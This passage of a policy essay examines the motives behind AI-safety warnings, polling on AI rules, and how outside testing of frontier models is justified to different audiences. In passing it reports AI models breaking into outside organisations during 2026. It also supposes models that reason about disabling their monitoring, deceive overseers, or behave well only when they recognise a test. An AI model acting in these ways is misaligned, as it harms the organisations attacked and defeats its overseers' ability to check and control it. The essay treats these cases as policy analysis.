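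It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies have commercial motives for warning about their products. A company that says its product may be powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling buyers that the product is powerful. The warning can make the company look responsible and its rivals careless. Anthropic built its brand around safety, so it would have a motive to warn even if its executives privately thought the danger small.

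Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain this way. Refusing the Pentagon put government business at risk, and disclosing that Claude models had broken into outside organisations was poor advertising for models that companies are supposed to be able to control. These actions make it more likely that the concern is sincere, but they do not prove it, because a reputation for principle could bring in more money from other customers than Anthropic loses from the government.

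Motive also matters less when others can check the claim. Hugging Face found the July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, so OpenAI could not have invented it as publicity. MIRI, which sells no AI models, has warned about extinction for two decades. Amodei's forecasts about much more capable systems are harder to check. A reader who distrusts him can give them little weight and still take the evidence from the break-ins seriously.

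### Which reasons persuade the public

Most Americans support AI testing and rules when pollsters ask about them in general terms. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. Around four in five wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and roughly seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems. The answers don't show which danger people had in mind. Someone afraid of extinction and someone worried about their bank details could choose the same option, particularly since the question about rules combined safety and data security.

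To find out which reason raises support, a researcher would have to assign people at random to read different reasons for the same rule, then ask everyone whether they support it. Comparing separate polls is not enough, because the questions, dates and samples differ. The groups also need to be large. Suppose 1,000 people read about cyberattacks and 64% support mandatory testing, while 1,000 others read about extinction and 60% support it. The margin of error for the difference is

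1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/1000 + 0.60 × 0.40/1000) ≈ 4.3 percentage points,

so chance alone could explain a gap of four points.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were large enough, but they measured concern about risks, not support for testing or security rules. They suggest that campaigners can mention extinction without making their audience stop caring about fraud. They don't show whether headlines about extinction make voters more willing to pay for government testing, since people can become more worried and also conclude that nothing will help.

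The attention a warning gets is weak evidence that it persuaded people. Coxon's post had a huge audience, but that doesn't show how many readers believed his warning or changed their minds about a law.

Changing the vocabulary may do little by itself. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". MIRI uses almost the same word for a machine that could end humanity, while the White House chose it to convey the technology's promise. A voter and a safety researcher may understand an official promise to lead the world in super intelligence very differently.

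### Outside testing, audience by audience

Outside testing appears in nearly all of these justifications. The table gives the main reason offered to each audience and an assessment of what it leaves unresolved. The reason offered to investors is about evaluation in general, including tests a company runs itself.

| Audience | Reason for testing | What the reason does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| British policymakers | Kyle: scientific evidence about the most serious risks helps them keep the country safe | How much risk should stop a release |
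| US security officials | NIST: independent measurement shows what frontier AI means for national security | What to do about dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate |
| European regulators | The EU code: outsiders check a developer's assessment of systemic risk, including loss of control | How much risk is acceptable |
| Investors | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Mint: inadequate evaluation could lead to incidents, regulation and a damaged reputation | Harm that exceeds the company's value |
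| Customers and the public | The accord, as quoted by The Western Journal: companies should build trust and make sure their technology behaves as intended | Faults that stay secret and so do not affect trust |
| People worried about loss of control | Amodei: evaluators confirm that a company has aligned and safeguarded its models | Whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test |

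All six audiences could welcome the same evaluator, but their concerns would differ if the evaluator found something ambiguous, such as a model that reasoned about how to disable its monitoring but did not attack anything. An investor might ask whether the finding would become public, a customer might ask whether it affected the product, and someone worried about loss of control might ask whether the company would stop training.

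### The case for leaving extinction out

An official who wants outside testing has good reasons not to mention extinction. Many of the people who must agree to the testing do not believe in the danger, but they can support it for other reasons. The accord is the clearest example. If signing it had meant endorsing a warning about the end of humanity, Trump would probably have refused, and others would not have this public commitment to hold the companies to.

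Justifying the measures on ordinary security grounds also gives regulators something they can measure. Regulators can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and require protections if it does. They have no comparable test for whether a future system will kill everyone. A law that required companies to prove their models won't cause extinction might block every model, or might block none if officials lost patience with it. Critics such as Khlaaf, who distrust forecasts that nobody can disprove, could accept a rule based on tests of what a model can do now.

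Such reasons may keep work going when the political mood changes. After the institutes were renamed, British researchers continued to study alignment and American officials continued to test unreleased models. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows whether the institutes would have lost their funding under their old names. CAISI still has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware.

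Giving only one of several reasons for a measure is not necessarily dishonest. A minister who believes that testing will prevent both fraud and extinction tells the truth when she says it will prevent fraud. Stix and Maas defended agreements in which each side keeps its own outlook.

### Scope, sufficiency and candour

Leaving the reason for the rules unstated can make them narrower. Under the June 2026 order, a model comes to the government's attention because it is good at hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at deceiving its overseers or improving other AI systems could fall outside the definition. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks" has a similar gap. People who fear superintelligence worry about a system that does not exist yet, and they believe it may be too late to act by the time anyone can demonstrate the risk.

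Rules can avoid this loss of scope. The European code includes loss of control without relying on extinction, and the accord covers training as well as deployment, which matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened before release. Both name the behaviour that companies should look for. Rules lose the most scope when they replace loss of control with a list of crimes that only people commit.

These justifications do more harm to the standard for how much security is enough. A company seeking public trust has done enough when people trust it, and one protecting shareholder value should spend no more than the company is worth. A government worried about hacking might be satisfied once a model's abilities no longer exceed those of the attackers it already faces. None of these purposes requires protection against a system that could defeat its own developers, which is the standard Christiano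 and MIRI care about. Officials could raise the standard later, but companies that had met the old one could fairly complain that the government had changed its purpose.

The last drawback is a loss of candour. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published its August testing framework. Some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible, since a published test can help attackers and lets developers train their models to pass. But outsiders who can see neither the test nor the reason for it cannot judge whether it covers loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", but they have little such evidence when a test is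 unpublished.

People may also feel deceived when they compare what a company tells different audiences. Anthropic states in a public filing that its technology may pose existential risks, and it also signed a public accord that talks about trust. Both statements can be true, but a reader who already suspects marketing could conclude that the company either frightens investors to protect itself from lawsuits or reassures the public to avoid regulation.

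Officials can discuss loss of control without predicting extinction. In one paragraph to a parliamentary committee, Kyle said that risks might come from the models themselves, that nobody yet knew their full extent, and that Britain could not ignore them. That was enough to justify research on alignment and control, and the committee could later ask what the researchers had found. It would not have been enough to justify an international ban on superintelligence, and supporters of a ban will still have to argue for it with their actual reasons.
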